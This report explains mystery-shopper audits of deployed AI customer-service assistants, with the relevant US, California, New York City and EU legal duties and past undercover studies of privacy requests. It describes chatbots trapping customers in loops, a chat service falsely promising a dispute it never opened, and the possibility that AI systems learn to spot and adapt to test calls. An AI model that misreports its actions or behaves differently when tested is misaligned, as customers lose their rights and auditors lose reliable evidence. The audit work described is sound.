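# Mystery-shopper audits of how deployed AI assistants handle requests for a human, an explanation or a correction

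## What a mystery-shopper audit of an AI assistant tests

In a mystery-shopper audit of an AI assistant, people or programs pose as ordinary customers, make planned requests to a company's deployed chat or voice system, and record how the company responds. The aim is to find out whether customers can still reach a human employee, learn the reasons for a decision or get a mistake corrected when a machine answers first.

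Suppose a bank customer opens the chat window in her banking app and types, "There's a $62 charge on here that isn't mine. Can anyone look at it?" The chatbot thanks her and links to a help article about why merchants' names on statements can look unfamiliar. She reads the article, still doesn't recognize the charge, and closes the window.

The bank may have missed two things. The customer probably wanted a person when she asked, "Can anyone look at it?" She also reported an unauthorized payment by saying it "isn't mine". When a US debit card customer reports such a payment in time, the bank must investigate, even if the customer doesn't use the word "dispute". The help article was plausible, since an unfamiliar merchant name does explain some puzzling charges. But nobody from the bank responded or began an investigation, and the bank's records may list her question as answered.

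An audit has to score the wish for a person and the dispute separately, because a chatbot can deal with one and not the other. It could have opened an investigation into the dispute without involving an employee, or transferred the conversation to an employee who then did nothing.

### Where the method comes from

An audit study is a field experiment in which testers make planned requests to real organizations that do not know which requests are tests. Social scientists and civil rights groups developed the design to detect discrimination in housing. In a paired test, two testers with similar incomes and histories, one Black and one white, ask the same landlord about the same apartment. A consistent gap in how many landlords treat the two testers is much stronger evidence of discrimination than a single refusal, which may only mean that the apartment is gone. The US Department of Housing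 and Urban Development ran such tests in 40 metropolitan areas in 1977. In hiring studies, researchers later replaced many of the testers with written applications. In 2004 the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan reported that fictitious résumés with white-sounding names drew about 50% more callbacks than matched résumés with Black-sounding names.

Businesses developed their own form of undercover testing, called mystery shopping. *Who's There?* (Madson, Gade and Srivastava, 2025), a review of mystery shopping by telephone, dates the term to the 1940s. It now covers almost any evaluation of customer service by people acting as customers, whether or not they buy anything. The main argument for secrecy is that people who know they are in a study tend to change their behavior, which researchers call the Hawthorne effect. A bank that knew which chats were tests could also route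 them to its best staff.

The method can also check whether a business obeys the law. Madson and colleagues describe a Dutch study in which 12 trained teenagers tried to order alcohol from 30 home-delivery services. No service asked for identification, and only four complied with the licensing law over the phone. In a study of American pharmacies that varied the caller, doctors and teenagers got similar answers about whether emergency contraception was in stock that day. But staff wrongly told teenage boys more often than teenage girls that they were too young to obtain it, a difference that a survey of pharmacy managers would probably have missed.

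Over the past decade or so, privacy researchers have used the same method to test compliance with data protection law, writing to companies as ordinary customers and asking for the personal data held on them. Those studies are the most similar to an assistant audit because they test a legal right that customers exercise by sending a message.

### Three kinds of request, in plain words or roundabout ones

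Audits of assistants focus on requests for a human, an explanation or a correction. In practice, customers usually need to request access to their own data first, since it is hard to correct a record, or dispute a decision based on it, without having seen it. Some of these are rights requests, which the law requires the organization to act on. Others depend on company policy or on where the customer lives. From 1 January 2027, for instance, businesses in California must try to connect customers stuck in a chatbot loop to a person within 15 minutes or call them back, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026).

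An audit of an AI assistant can keep the customer the same and vary the wording of the request, unlike a discrimination audit, which varies the customer and keeps the request the same. The request can be explicit, naming what the customer wants, or implicit, leaving it unstated but clear enough for a reasonable employee to understand.

| What the customer wants | Explicit request | Implicit request |
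|---|---|---|
| A human | "Connect me to a person." | "Can anyone look at this?" |
| Access to data | "Send me the data you hold on me." | "What have you actually got on file about me?" |
| An explanation | "Give me the reasons for your decision to decline my application." | "I've never missed a payment, so I don't get how this was a no." |
| A correction | "Please correct the address on my record." | "I haven't lived there since 2019." |

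The reasonable-employee standard is meant to keep the test fair. "This fee is ridiculous" may be a complaint, a request for a refund or just an expression of frustration, and an auditor who counted every such remark as a missed request could make any company look bad. An audit limited to explicit requests, however, would mostly test whether the assistant responds to the right phrase. Customers who know their rights or have learned to keep typing "agent" would do well on it, but the customer with the $62 charge might not.

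### The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's 2023 warning

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the US federal agency that oversees consumer lending and banking, described this problem in June 2023, before most banks were using language models to serve customers. *Chatbots in consumer finance* lists several legal risks, including that the technology "may fail to recognize that a consumer is invoking their federal rights". All ten of the largest US commercial banks were using chatbots by then, and the report cites an estimate that 37% of the US population had dealt with a bank's chatbot in 2022.

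Much of the industry still used rule-based chatbots, which look for keywords and return preset replies. The CFPB wrote that with such a system, "only specific words or syntax" may start a dispute. A customer who types that a charge isn't hers, rather than "dispute a transaction", gets the preset reply for "charge" instead of the dispute form. The CFPB made the same criticism of human representatives who work from tight scripts, and it noted that people with limited English would find it especially hard to come up with the right phrase.

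Its evidence came largely from consumers' complaints. Several described what the Bureau called "doom loops", in which a chatbot repeats unhelpful answers and offers no way to reach a human. One person had received a collection notice for a debt they said they did not owe, and the company's chat kept telling them to log in, though they had no account. Another had a credit card payment due that day and expected a late fee because the virtual assistant "kept sending me in circles". A third had spent two weeks trying to reach someone because a mortgage company could not pull a credit report that the automated line described as unfrozen.

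These accounts are believable and show how the failure happens, but they cannot show how often it happens. The Bureau quoted eight complaints and did not send testers or estimate a failure rate.

The Bureau may also no longer fully support the warning. In May 2025, under new leadership, it withdrew 67 guidance documents in a notice titled *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal*. The chatbot report is not on the list, but this is little evidence of continued support, because the report was not presented as guidance and included a note disclaiming any intention to impose obligations or interpret the law. The Bureau did withdraw its circulars on explaining credit decisions made with complex algorithms and on investigating disputed credit reports, though the underlying statutes remain in force.

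The CFPB has since archived its 2023 press release about chatbots under a notice that the contents "may be outdated". The archiving need not reflect a view about chatbots in particular, since *In ongoing records purge, CFPB deletes supervisory reports* (Berry, 2026) describes the removal of more than a decade of consumer guidance and public records from the Bureau's website. The Bureau appears not to have publicly reaffirmed or disowned the report.

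In any case, the bureau is now less able to act on such a warning. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported on 1 December 2026 in *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* that the agency had opened one new enforcement case since adopting its new priorities, compared with 8 to 56 a year historically. Its staff had fallen by almost 40% between January 2025 and July 2026. The 2023 report is best read as a historical account of how an older generation of chatbots could fail, written by an agency that now does much less supervision.

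### Why the live product has to be the thing tested

Language models have largely removed the keyword problem. A current model very likely understands that "that charge isn't mine" reports an unauthorized payment, and a developer could confirm this in a laboratory. But that test would not show what happens when the bank's customers type the phrase, because they use a deployed assistant, which combines the model with the company's instructions, software tools and ways to pass a conversation to staff.

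Even when the model understands a message, the outcome depends on the rest of the product. The company's instructions must let the assistant act on the request, rather than, say, requiring two help articles before any transfer. The assistant needs a working connection to the system in which the bank opens disputes. If the customer wants a person, an employee must be on shift, and the hand-off (the actual transfer to an employee, or a booked contact with one) must reach them. A company can change any of these without changing the model, so an audit result applies only to the product as it was when tested.

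A transcript alone may reveal little about whether an assistant did what it promised. In a January 2023 complaint that the CFPB quoted, a bank's chat service told a customer that it would open a dispute and that conditional credit would arrive within 48 hours. Anyone scoring only that transcript would have marked it a success, but the following week there was no credit and no dispute in the system. In a second chat, the service confirmed that no dispute had been opened in the first and made the same promises again. The customer was on a third chat by the time of the complaint.

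The deploying company's incentives also matter, and a laboratory test of a model leaves them out. The CFPB put the saving from chatbots at about $0.70 per customer interaction, a figure taken from a 2017 market forecast. It added that people cannot choose their mortgage servicer or credit reporting company, and that they can choose a bank but discover the quality of its customer service only after signing up. Such a company loses little by making a human hard to reach. The CFPB also suggested that automated systems may be less likely than people to waive a fee. That is plausible, but the only support it cited was a news investigation into rent-setting software.

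Accusations against AI assistants have continued even as models have improved. In February 2026 Bilt, which offers credit cards that customers can use to pay rent, moved its cards to new partners. Banking Dive reported that the consumer group Protect Borrowers then sent the CFPB a letter alleging that the move had led to payment errors and poor service from AI-powered chatbots. The group's release, *Following Reports of Bilt Card 2.0 Meltdown* (2026), used the phrase "Doom-Loops, Detours, and Dead-Ends". These are an advocacy group's claims about one company during a difficult month. The CFPB handled the matter through talks with Bilt, which agreed to reimburse fees for more than 500 newly identified customers. The CFPB's public account does not mention chatbots, and it is still unknown whether, or how often, Bilt's assistant failed to transfer customers to a human. A few hundred test conversations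 that spring could have provided much of the answer.

### What an audit adds to complaints, surveys and company figures

Regulators have more complaints than any other kind of evidence, but complaints are a poor basis for estimating a failure rate because nobody knows how many similar conversations went well. Complaint totals also change for reasons unrelated to service. Complaints to the CFPB rose from 3.2 million in 2024 to 6.6 million in 2025, and Berry (2026), in *CFPB makes changes to complaint portal, citing abuse*, reported that the Bureau blamed credit repair firms and social media influencers for misusing the system. In August 2026 the CFPB stopped publishing complaint narratives on the grounds that they are unverified, one-sided and unrepresentative. Researchers lose a public source of leads as a result, though much of the Bureau's reasoning seems reasonable.

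The opposite error, missing an implicit request, gets less attention. A customer who does not know that saying "isn't mine" started a legal process has no reason to complain that the bank ignored it, so these errors are likely to be scarce in complaint data even if they are common. Complaints can also be vague about who was at fault. The customer whose dispute vanished wrote of chat "agents", who may have been software or people.

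Satisfaction surveys have a related weakness because customers can rate only what they noticed. A pleasant chatbot that never opened a customer's dispute might still score well. The CFPB cited a survey in which 80% of people who had used a chatbot came away more frustrated and 78% needed a human after the chatbot failed them. These figures do not show what the respondents had asked for, how they worded it, or whether a person eventually helped.

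Companies hold far more data than anyone else, but the figures they publish tend to measure use. Bank of America, for example, reported that its assistant Erica had passed one billion interactions by October 2022. Customer service departments also track "containment", the share of conversations that end without a human employee. By that measure, the customer who gave up on her $62 charge counts as a success. Internal logs can also leave out requests. If the software that missed a request also labels conversations by topic, the request won't be counted.

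In an audit, the tester writes the messages and so knows from the start what the customer wants and how many attempts will be made. The tester can send the same words to 40 banks, or an explicit and an implicit version of a request to the same bank, and compare the responses. Control conversations, which are matched to the test conversations but contain no request, show how often the assistant transfers people anyway. The tester can also go back a week later to check whether a dispute the assistant promised to open exists.

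Anonymous testers can follow only some customer journeys. Madson and colleagues point to a mystery-shopping study of banks that covered opening an account, requesting a card and asking about a loan, and that probably could not have gone further. To dispute a real charge, for example, a tester would need an account with one on it. Madson and colleagues also warn that AI systems may become able to filter out test calls or adapt to them, which would defeat the purpose of testing in secret. An audit measures how an assistant treats a given request, but researchers would need the company's own conversations to learn how many real customers phrase theirs that way.

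## Deciding what counts as honoring a request

Before sending any messages, an auditor has to write down what a company must do to pass. Where a law creates the duty, the auditor can base the standard on its text by working out which companies and customers it covers, what triggers the duty, what the company must then do, and how long it has. Where no law applies, the auditor can still set a standard, such as a hand-off to a person within three messages, but a company that misses it has given poor service without breaking a law.

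Identical requests can create different legal obligations. A chat message that can oblige a bank to investigate a $62 debit card charge may not be enough for a credit card charge, because the federal billing-error procedure for credit cards generally requires written notice sent to a particular address.

### California's 15-minute rule

California enacted Assembly Bill 1609, the Right to Human Customer Service Act, on 28 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The final text, in CalMatters' *AB 1609* (2026), covers businesses with more than $500 million in gross annual revenue nationally. It protects people who live in California, judged by the address on their account, so a tester in Ohio would need an account with a California address. The law exempts services that offer a free option, hospitals' communications about care and billing, business-to-business lines, and telephone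 and water services that comply with the state's service rules. It does not exempt banks, but it does exempt consumer reporting agencies, so it doesn't help a customer trying to correct a credit report through a credit bureau's chatbot.

Under the law, a covered business must provide a "simple customer service feature" in every channel where it serves customers, and the time limit starts when a customer uses that feature to request an employee. The feature is sufficient if it lets customers ask through "commonly understood commands, prompts, menu selections, or verbal requests". PYMNTS described the law as a way out of a chatbot loop, but the duty applies whether or not the customer is stuck in one.

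"Connect me to a person" should easily qualify as a request for a human, but "Can anyone look at it?" is much less certain. An auditor could argue that most people would understand the second as a request for a person. The company could reply that its assistant displays a button and accepts "agent" and "representative", and that the customer used none of these. The law has yet to take effect and no court has interpreted it, so for now an auditor would be wise to use explicit requests to test legal compliance and implicit ones to test service.

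Once a customer makes the request, the business must make a good-faith effort either to connect them to an employee within 15 minutes or to give them a specific appointment within one business day. It must also try to keep any later wait under 15 minutes and the total wait under an hour. These duties apply during regular business hours, which the law sets at ten hours a day, five days a week, or eight hours a day, seven days a week. The 15-minute limit does not apply to requests sent by email, web form or voicemail, and pharmacies can instead return a call within one business hour.

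An auditor therefore has to record the time of the request and be available for any scheduled call to see whether it comes. AB 1609 does not require the employee to have the power to solve the problem, so a prompt transfer to someone who cannot reverse the $62 charge would satisfy it.

Only public prosecutors can enforce the law, so customers cannot sue under it. Penalties run up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one. The law excuses failures caused by unforeseen circumstances or emergencies, including computer and telephone outages.

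### The objections to AB 1609

A union, the Communications Workers of America, District 9, sponsored the bill. It argued that customers were losing hours to scripted replies and long holds, and that failing to reach someone could put their health or employment at risk. It also said it wanted to protect customer service jobs.

A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the 19 March 2026 version. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Customer service chatbots* (2026), the coalition predicted "massive costs" and objected that one standard could not suit every kind of business. It warned that "artificial time limits" would stress employees, rush them into mistakes and compromise data security. It also objected that online platforms would have to start offering telephone support, even for free services.

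Lawmakers addressed much of this by amending the bill. An early version gave businesses five minutes to provide a human. By mid-April the bill required a good-faith effort within 15 minutes, a change that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection said significantly reduced the compliance burden. The final law lets a company offer an appointment instead, and does not require it to open a telephone line or any other new channel. It also drops the April version's requirements that companies estimate the wait and let the customer choose between text, email and phone.

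The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Customer service chatbots* (2026), written for a hearing on 30 June, lists the California Bankers Association and the technology group TechNet among those still opposed to the bill. InternetWorks complained that the bill treated a free app, a paid subscription, a business tool and an online marketplace alike. That objection is weaker against the final text, which excludes services with a free option and exempts business-to-business lines.

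The staffing objection is stronger. A company that promises to answer within 15 minutes needs enough employees for its busiest hours, or a reliable way to book people in for the next day. AB 1609 limits how long customers wait and sets no limit on how long an employee may spend with each of them, but a growing queue could still pressure staff to hurry. The April version had an exception for cases where strict timing might increase fraud or unauthorized access. The final law has no such exception, though a company could argue that careful identity checks are part of a reasonable system.

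Legislative staff cited several surveys in their analyses of the bill. In one by Ipsos, a polling company, 85% of respondents said they usually needed a human to solve their problem. In another, of 594 consumers, 81% said they would rather wait at least a minute for a person than deal with an AI assistant immediately. Senate committee staff wrote that "everybody hates" generative AI chatbots. The surveys are good evidence that people want a human available, but they cannot show that 15 minutes is the right limit or what it would cost to meet.

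The Senate Judiciary Committee also quoted OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who said in 2025 that an AI system answering customer calls "does not make mistakes". If assistants become that good, few customers will ask for a person, and the law should cost companies little.

### New York City's proposal and the EU's rule for financial services

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection proposed a different approach on 20 October 2026. Sundaram (2026) reported in *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots* that the rule would apply to any company doing business in the city, wherever it is based, if technology handles all or "substantially all" of the communication. The rule would cover old telephone menus as well as AI assistants. The proposal cited research by Protect Borrowers and a center at Columbia Law School.

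The proposal is probably weaker than short accounts of it suggest. Gold (2026), in *Mamdani takes on AI chatbot ‘doom loops’ in New York*, described a duty to connect people quickly to a human if a chatbot cannot fulfill their requests. *Your Bot Answered. Nobody Helped* (2026), a fuller account by the commentator Markus Brinsa, describes a more flexible rule. A business with no route to a person would be presumed to be breaking the rule but could rebut the presumption. The route would be a single step, such as pressing 0 or saying "agent", that puts the customer in a queue with an estimated wait. If nobody is available or the queue is unreasonably long, the business could offer one of seven alternatives, including a contact form, an email address or a callback with a stated timeframe.

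Other parts of the proposal apply even if the customer never asks for a person. Ashurst Perkins Coie's *New York City proposes rules for automated customer service* describes a duty to tell customers at the start that they are not dealing with a human. The proposal would also make it a deceptive practice to promise customer service and then repeatedly and unreasonably send people to menus that do not address their problem, or give them irrelevant or wrong answers. That could help a customer who never thought to type "agent", but the customer with the $62 charge left after getting only one unhelpful article, which is hard to call "repeatedly".

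Fines would start at $525 and rise to $3,500 for third and later violations, and companies would owe restitution to the customers they harmed. According to Brinsa, businesses would also have to count, at least once a year, how many automated conversations were resolved without a transfer and how many came from customers who had used the system in the previous 72 hours. A regulator could compare those counts with audit results.

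The rule was still only proposed on 17 November 2026, according to *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a client alert from the law firm WilmerHale. The city had scheduled a public hearing for 19 November. The department's commissioner said that the start date would depend on how many comments arrived, and that companies would then get a transition period. Until the rule takes effect, auditors can use it as a benchmark for good service but cannot report breaches of it.

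The European Union already has a narrower right to human intervention. Directive 2023/2673, which member states had to apply from 19 June 2026, covers financial services sold at a distance, such as loans and insurance bought online. If the seller uses an online tool such as a chatbot, the customer can request and obtain human intervention before signing the contract and, "in justified cases", afterwards. The person who responds must use the language of the pre-contract information. The directive doesn't specify a maximum wait in minutes, so an auditor who wants a deadline has to find one in national law or set a service standard.

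The European Commission has considered wider protection as part of a planned consumer law, the Digital Fairness Act, and its preparatory work raised the problem of customers who can reach only a chatbot. Because the Act is only planned, companies cannot be in breach of it. Outside financial services, whether an EU customer with a late parcel can insist on dealing with a person depends mainly on national law or company policy.

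### Requests for data, corrections and explanations

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives customers much broader rights over their data. They can obtain a copy of the personal data an organization holds on them (Article 15) and have inaccurate data corrected (Article 16). Under Article 12, the organization has one month to respond. It can take two more months if requests are complex or numerous, but must tell the customer about the extension within the first month. It can also request more information if it has reasonable doubts about who is asking, so an assistant that asks for identification has not failed the test.

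Customers can request their personal data in any form and without citing the law, according to guidelines on the GDPR's right of access from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators. A request sent through a contact channel that the company provides generally counts, even if the company prefers another. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office takes a similar view of UK law and accepts requests made aloud or through social media. "What have you actually got on file about me?" should therefore count as a request when a customer types it into a company's own chat window. The company need not act on a message sent to an address that it never offered for such requests.

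Implicit corrections are slightly harder to judge. "I haven't lived there since 2019" contains no request, but a reasonable employee would update the address or ask for the new one. The GDPR separately requires organizations to take reasonable steps to keep personal data accurate. The company has probably not met that duty if its assistant replies "Thanks for letting us know" and changes nothing.

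The right to human intervention under Article 22 of the GDPR is easy to confuse with a right to customer service. It applies to decisions made solely by automated means that have legal or similarly significant effects, such as the refusal of a loan. When the law allows such a decision because of a contract or the customer's consent, the customer can obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result. The company honors a request for intervention only if someone able to change the decision genuinely reviews it, so transferring the customer to an employee who just reads out the refusal would not count.

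For these automated decisions, Article 15 also entitles the customer to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The EU's Court of Justice explained what that means in its *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* ruling of 27 February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit check. The Court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to turn her data into the result. Telling her how far different data would have changed the outcome might be enough, but giving her a complex formula would not. A company that claims trade secrecy must give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which then weighs the competing interests.

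An auditor would fail the explanation "Our system considers many factors," but could pass one that names the data that counted against the customer and explains how a different payment history would have affected the score.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation for people significantly affected by a decision that an organization made using certain high-risk AI systems. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, it can apply when a human made the final decision with the system's help. The organization must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the rules that define high-risk systems to as late as December 2027. Article 86 is in another part of the Act but depends on that definition, so an auditor should confirm its legal status on the test date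 before counting a missing explanation as a breach.

US law is more fragmented. For debit cards and other electronic payments, Regulation E lets a customer report an error orally or in writing within 60 days after the bank sends the statement showing it. The notice must identify the customer and the account and indicate why the customer thinks there is an error. "There's a $62 charge on here that isn't mine", typed while logged in, contains most of what the bank needs. The bank then generally has 10 business days to investigate, or up to 45 days if it provisionally credits the money. It can ask for written confirmation of an oral report but must still begin investigating.

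The official commentary on Regulation E lets a bank require customers to report errors to a particular phone number or address, provided it has reasonable procedures for directing them there. An assistant that replies "Please call our disputes line at this number" might therefore pass the legal test, but one that sends only an article about merchants' names probably would not.

Regulation Z's rules for credit card billing errors are stricter about form. The customer must send a written notice within 60 days to the address the card issuer gives for that purpose. The notice can be electronic if the issuer has said it accepts electronic notices. The issuer must then acknowledge the notice within 30 days and resolve the matter within two billing cycles or 90 days, whichever comes first.

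When a lender refuses credit, Regulation B requires it to give the applicant the specific reasons or explain how to ask for them. If the applicant asks within 60 days, the lender must provide the reasons within 30 days. If the refusal letter already gave the reasons, an assistant that cannot explain the decision provides poor service, but the lender may still have met this rule.

California's privacy law also gives consumers the right to access and correct their personal data. Businesses normally have 45 days to respond, but the law excludes much of the data banks hold about their customers. A business that receives a request through the wrong channel must either accept it or explain how to submit it properly. An assistant can therefore pass the first step by giving accurate directions, but it fails if it ignores the request.

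### The pass marks side by side

| Request | Law and coverage | What triggers the duty | What must follow, and when |
|---|---|---|---|
| A human | California, AB 1609: businesses with revenue over $500 million, from 1 January 2027 | A request through the company's feature for reaching an employee | Good-faith effort to connect within 15 minutes, or an appointment within one business day |
| A human | New York City, proposed rule: companies doing business in the city | Use of an automated system; no request needed | A one-step route to a queue, or an alternative contact |
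| A human | EU, Directive 2023/2673: financial services sold at a distance | A request before the contract, or later in justified cases | Human intervention; no fixed number of minutes |
| Human review of a decision | EU, GDPR Article 22: significant, solely automated decisions | A request for review or a challenge to the decision | A genuine review; response within one month, extendable by two |
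| Access to data | EU, GDPR Article 15: organizations holding personal data | Any understandable request through a suitable channel | A copy within one month, extendable by two |
| Access or correction | California privacy law: businesses above certain thresholds | A request the business can verify; it must accept or redirect one sent the wrong way | Response within 45 days, extendable to 90 |
| A correction to a record | EU, GDPR Article 16 | Any understandable request | Correction without undue delay; response within one month, extendable by two |
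| A correction to a debit payment | US, Regulation E | Oral or written notice within 60 days of the statement | Investigation within 10 business days, or usually 45 days with provisional credit |
| A correction to a credit card bill | US, Regulation Z | Written notice to the specified address within 60 days | Acknowledgment in 30 days; resolution within two billing cycles, at most 90 days |
| An explanation | EU, GDPR Article 15: significant, solely automated decisions | Any understandable request | An intelligible account of how the data led to the result, within one month, extendable by two |
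| An explanation | EU, AI Act Article 86: decisions using certain high-risk systems | A request from the person affected | The system's role and main elements of the decision; start date needs checking |
| An explanation | US, Regulation B: refusals of credit | A request within 60 days of the notice, if it gave no reasons | Specific reasons within 30 days |

### Reporting breaches of law separately from poor service

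Some of these duties arise whenever the customer's meaning is clear, regardless of wording. Others arise only when the customer uses a recognizable command or sends the message to the right place. An assistant that misses a hint can therefore commit a probable breach in one row of the table and merely provide bad service in another.

Suppose auditors send 100 messages such as "Can anyone look at this?" to assistants covered by AB 1609, and 60 lead to no hand-off. Most of these customers did not get the person they evidently wanted, but possibly none of the 60 cases is a breach. The auditors also send 100 plainly worded requests for data to companies in the EU, and 30 receive no response within a month. Those 30 are probably breaches. Reporting "90 failures out of 200" would overstate the lawbreaking and obscure a serious problem with access requests. The rubric for coding transcripts therefore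 needs separate legal and service marks for each conversation.

An unanswered request, even an explicit one, rarely proves a breach of AB 1609's time limit. A company satisfies the good-faith requirement with "commercially reasonable and practicable standards that are designed and intended to achieve compliance", so a prosecutor has to examine the company's system as well as one customer's wait. If a tester types "agent" on a Tuesday afternoon and waits 22 minutes, the transcript would look much the same whether the cause was deliberate understaffing, an unexpected rush or an outage that the law excuses.

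Repeated tests help. A company that connects 95% of customers on time would still fail at least one of 40 independent tests about 87% of the time, so one failure means little. Its chance of failing ten or more would be below 1 in 10,000, so ten failures would be strong evidence that a company does not normally reach 95%, provided the tests took place on different days and did not all hit the same outage. AB 1609 does not set 95% as the standard, though, and a prosecutor would still want the company's staffing plans and records of waiting times.

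A single transcript can be stronger evidence when the duty does not depend on good faith. AB 1609 prohibits a covered business from representing that its customer service chatbot is human, and requires a way to request an employee during business hours. Neither duty has the good-faith qualification. If a chatbot tells a tester that it is a person, or the chat offers no way to request an employee, the transcript is much better evidence of a breach than one showing a slow transfer.

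## What undercover audits of privacy requests did and found

Undercover studies of privacy requests go back to at least 2014, and their success rates range from 15% to 65%. Some of that spread reflects differences between companies and years, but much of it probably comes from researchers' different decisions about how to word the request, how often to chase a reply and what to count as an answer. Auditors of AI assistants have to make the same decisions.

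### The German app and website studies

*Obtaining personal data and asking for erasure* (Herrmann and Lindemann, 2016) is a good template for such an audit. Herrmann and Lindemann tested the vendors of 150 smartphone apps and the owners of 120 websites, all popular in Germany. For each app, they invented a customer with a random German name and birth date and used the app for a few minutes. They also recorded the data the app sent over the internet, so they knew some of what the vendor should have.

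A week later, the "customer" sent the vendor an informal email asking for all the personal data it had stored and its reasons for collecting the data. If no satisfactory answer came within a week, the customer sent a second email that cited the German data protection act and threatened to notify the regulator.

The researchers called a reply satisfactory only if it contained the actual values they had seen the app transmit or, where they had seen none, said so. They marked a reply incomplete if it only listed the kinds of data the vendor usually collects or pointed to a privacy policy. By this standard, 22% of app vendors answered the first email satisfactorily, and 43% had done so after the second. Another 39% never replied.

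The study can't show how much of the rise from 22% to 43% came from mentioning the law, because the second email was also a reminder, which may have been enough for some vendors. Others were just slow, and their replies to the first email arrived after the one-week cutoff. To isolate the effect of the wording, the researchers would have had to send the informal email to half the vendors and the formal one to the other half at the same time. An audit that compares implicit and explicit requests to an assistant needs the same design, because a customer who hints and then asks plainly is also repeating the request.

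Herrmann and Lindemann also asked vendors to delete the 56 app accounts they had been able to create. An outsider cannot see whether a vendor has erased an account, so they tried to log in with the old password, then to reset it, and then to register again with the same details. By these tests, 54% of the accounts were gone after the first request and 57% after the second. The researchers revived five accounts that had supposedly been deleted.

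For *How do app vendors respond to subject access requests?* (2020), Kröger, Lindemann and Herrmann contacted the vendors of 225 apps in three rounds between 2015 and 2019. Depending on the round, vendors fulfilled 15% to 53% of the requests, and 19% to 26% of vendors were unreachable or did not reply. The first round used an informal email, while the later two cited the law and threatened to involve the regulator. Because the GDPR also took effect during the study, in May 2018, the researchers could not tell how much of the change after the first round came from the new law and how much from the sterner wording.

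The success rate then fell between the GDPR's start and the end of the study. Both later emails were formal, so tone probably does not explain the decline. Researchers who had run a single round in 2018 would have missed it.

Kröger and his colleagues suspected that some silent vendors were only pretending to be hard to reach. They wrote to these vendors again under another false identity, offering to promote their apps on a blog or YouTube channel. According to Help Net Security's *The state of GDPR compliance in the mobile app space*, 31% of the vendors that had been silent in the first round replied, as did 22% of those silent in the third. Many replied within hours, so someone was evidently reading those inboxes. The offer was an early form of the control conversation, but a poorly matched one, because a vendor has a commercial reason to answer an offer of free publicity.

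### Misread requests and stock replies

For *Shattering one-way mirrors* (2018), Ausloos and Dewitte had three law students register with 66 online services, use them, request their personal data and chase the replies at least once a month. After five months, 26% of the services had never responded. None had given a complete answer at the first attempt. The students compared the responses with what they had entered at registration and with the trackers on each website, and judged 67% insufficient. They knew more about data protection than most customers and had a thesis to motivate them, so ordinary customers would probably have fared worse.

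Several services mistook a request to see data for a request to delete it. One asked, "do you want us to erase your data?", and some deleted students' accounts. Another told a student to provide a court-ordered subpoena. Some companies closed support tickets because they had decided for themselves that their answer was good enough, so their records might well show those requests as resolved.

*Collectively exercising the right of access* (Mahieu, Asghari and van Eeten, 2018) reports on 106 requests that two of the researchers and five volunteers sent for their own data, mostly by letter and mostly to Dutch organizations. They used templates based largely on one from the Dutch privacy regulator. The requests also asked where the data came from, why the organization had collected them and who else had received them. The senders followed up with a reminder after four weeks, which was then the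 legal deadline, and another two weeks later saying they might go to the regulator. About 80% of the requests eventually got a reply, but only 22% of the organizations answered every part.

One volunteer wrote to Ziggo, a large cable company. A customer service representative phoned within two days to ask whether she had a problem, perhaps with her password. A complaints manager then called, also unsure what to do with the letter, and pointed her to the company's website. The same day she received a privacy policy explaining the right she was trying to use. She wrote again with a more specific request, but nine months and one reminder later she still had no data. Two employees had discussed her letter with her, and neither recognized it as something the company had to act on. Human staff can fail in this way too, so an audit that finds the same failure in an AI assistant does not show that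 human staff would do better.

Mahieu and his colleagues also compared replies and found that an organisation's first answer could be unreliable. Amsterdam's Schiphol airport told four participants, in identical letters, that it held no personal data about them, even though one had asked about a particular flight and another about the airport's Wi-Fi tracking. Two earlier researchers had seen one of Schiphol's replies on its own and thought it rather good. After a follow-up letter, the airport acknowledged that it kept luggage and boarding-pass data for a few days. Similarly, the Dutch employee insurance agency told a participant that it used none of her data, then sent many pages of it, including detailed income records, after she quoted its own website.

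Follow-up letters generally worked better than more specific first requests. Only three of the 16 requests for particular kinds of data got a direct answer, while almost all of the 13 follow-up letters did. The numbers are small, but an auditor who stopped at the first reply would have recorded several false denials as true.

### Checking whether an answer is complete

A tester needs to know what data a company holds to judge whether its reply is complete. For *A Study on Subject Data Access in Online Advertising after the GDPR* (2019), Urban, Tatang and colleagues created browser profiles, visited websites that carried the trackers of 38 advertising companies, and recorded the identifying numbers in the cookies. They contacted the companies in June 2018 and again in September. Their messages were informal and cited no law, but included the cookie numbers, which few customers would know how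 to find.

By the deadline, 14 companies had given access to data in the first round and only eight in the second, three months later. The number claiming to hold no data rose from seven to 13. Some of these claims may have been true, because companies can delete tracking data quickly. Urban and his colleagues judged that people had written 57% of the early replies in June but only 17% of the replies in September.

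Companies also disagreed about when the one-month deadline began. Eight counted from the day they had received all the paperwork they wanted, though customers could not have known in advance what that would be. One asked for a signed affidavit after a week, received it, and five days later said it would now "start the process" and reply within 30 days. An auditor therefore needs to decide beforehand when the month starts and which requests for more information can pause it.

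*Needle in the Haystack* (Pöhn, Mörsdorf and Hommel, 2023) tested 27 online services with a mix of real and invented customers. The researchers logged what they did on each account and compared the log with the data they got back. The copies from eBay and Amazon seemed complete, but Instagram's lacked comments and likes, and AliExpress's lacked saved products and searches. Six services did not answer. Reddit sent a download link that expired before the promised date, so a tester who scored only the reply would have counted it as a success.

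*Needle in the Haystack* reports overall percentages that are hard to reconcile, so its findings on individual services are more useful. It also found that requests made through a website, app or chat function took about 70 hours on average, compared with 374 hours by email, and more often produced usable files. If the same is true of other companies, an assistant may serve customers better by sending them to a working download page than by offering to pass their message to a colleague.

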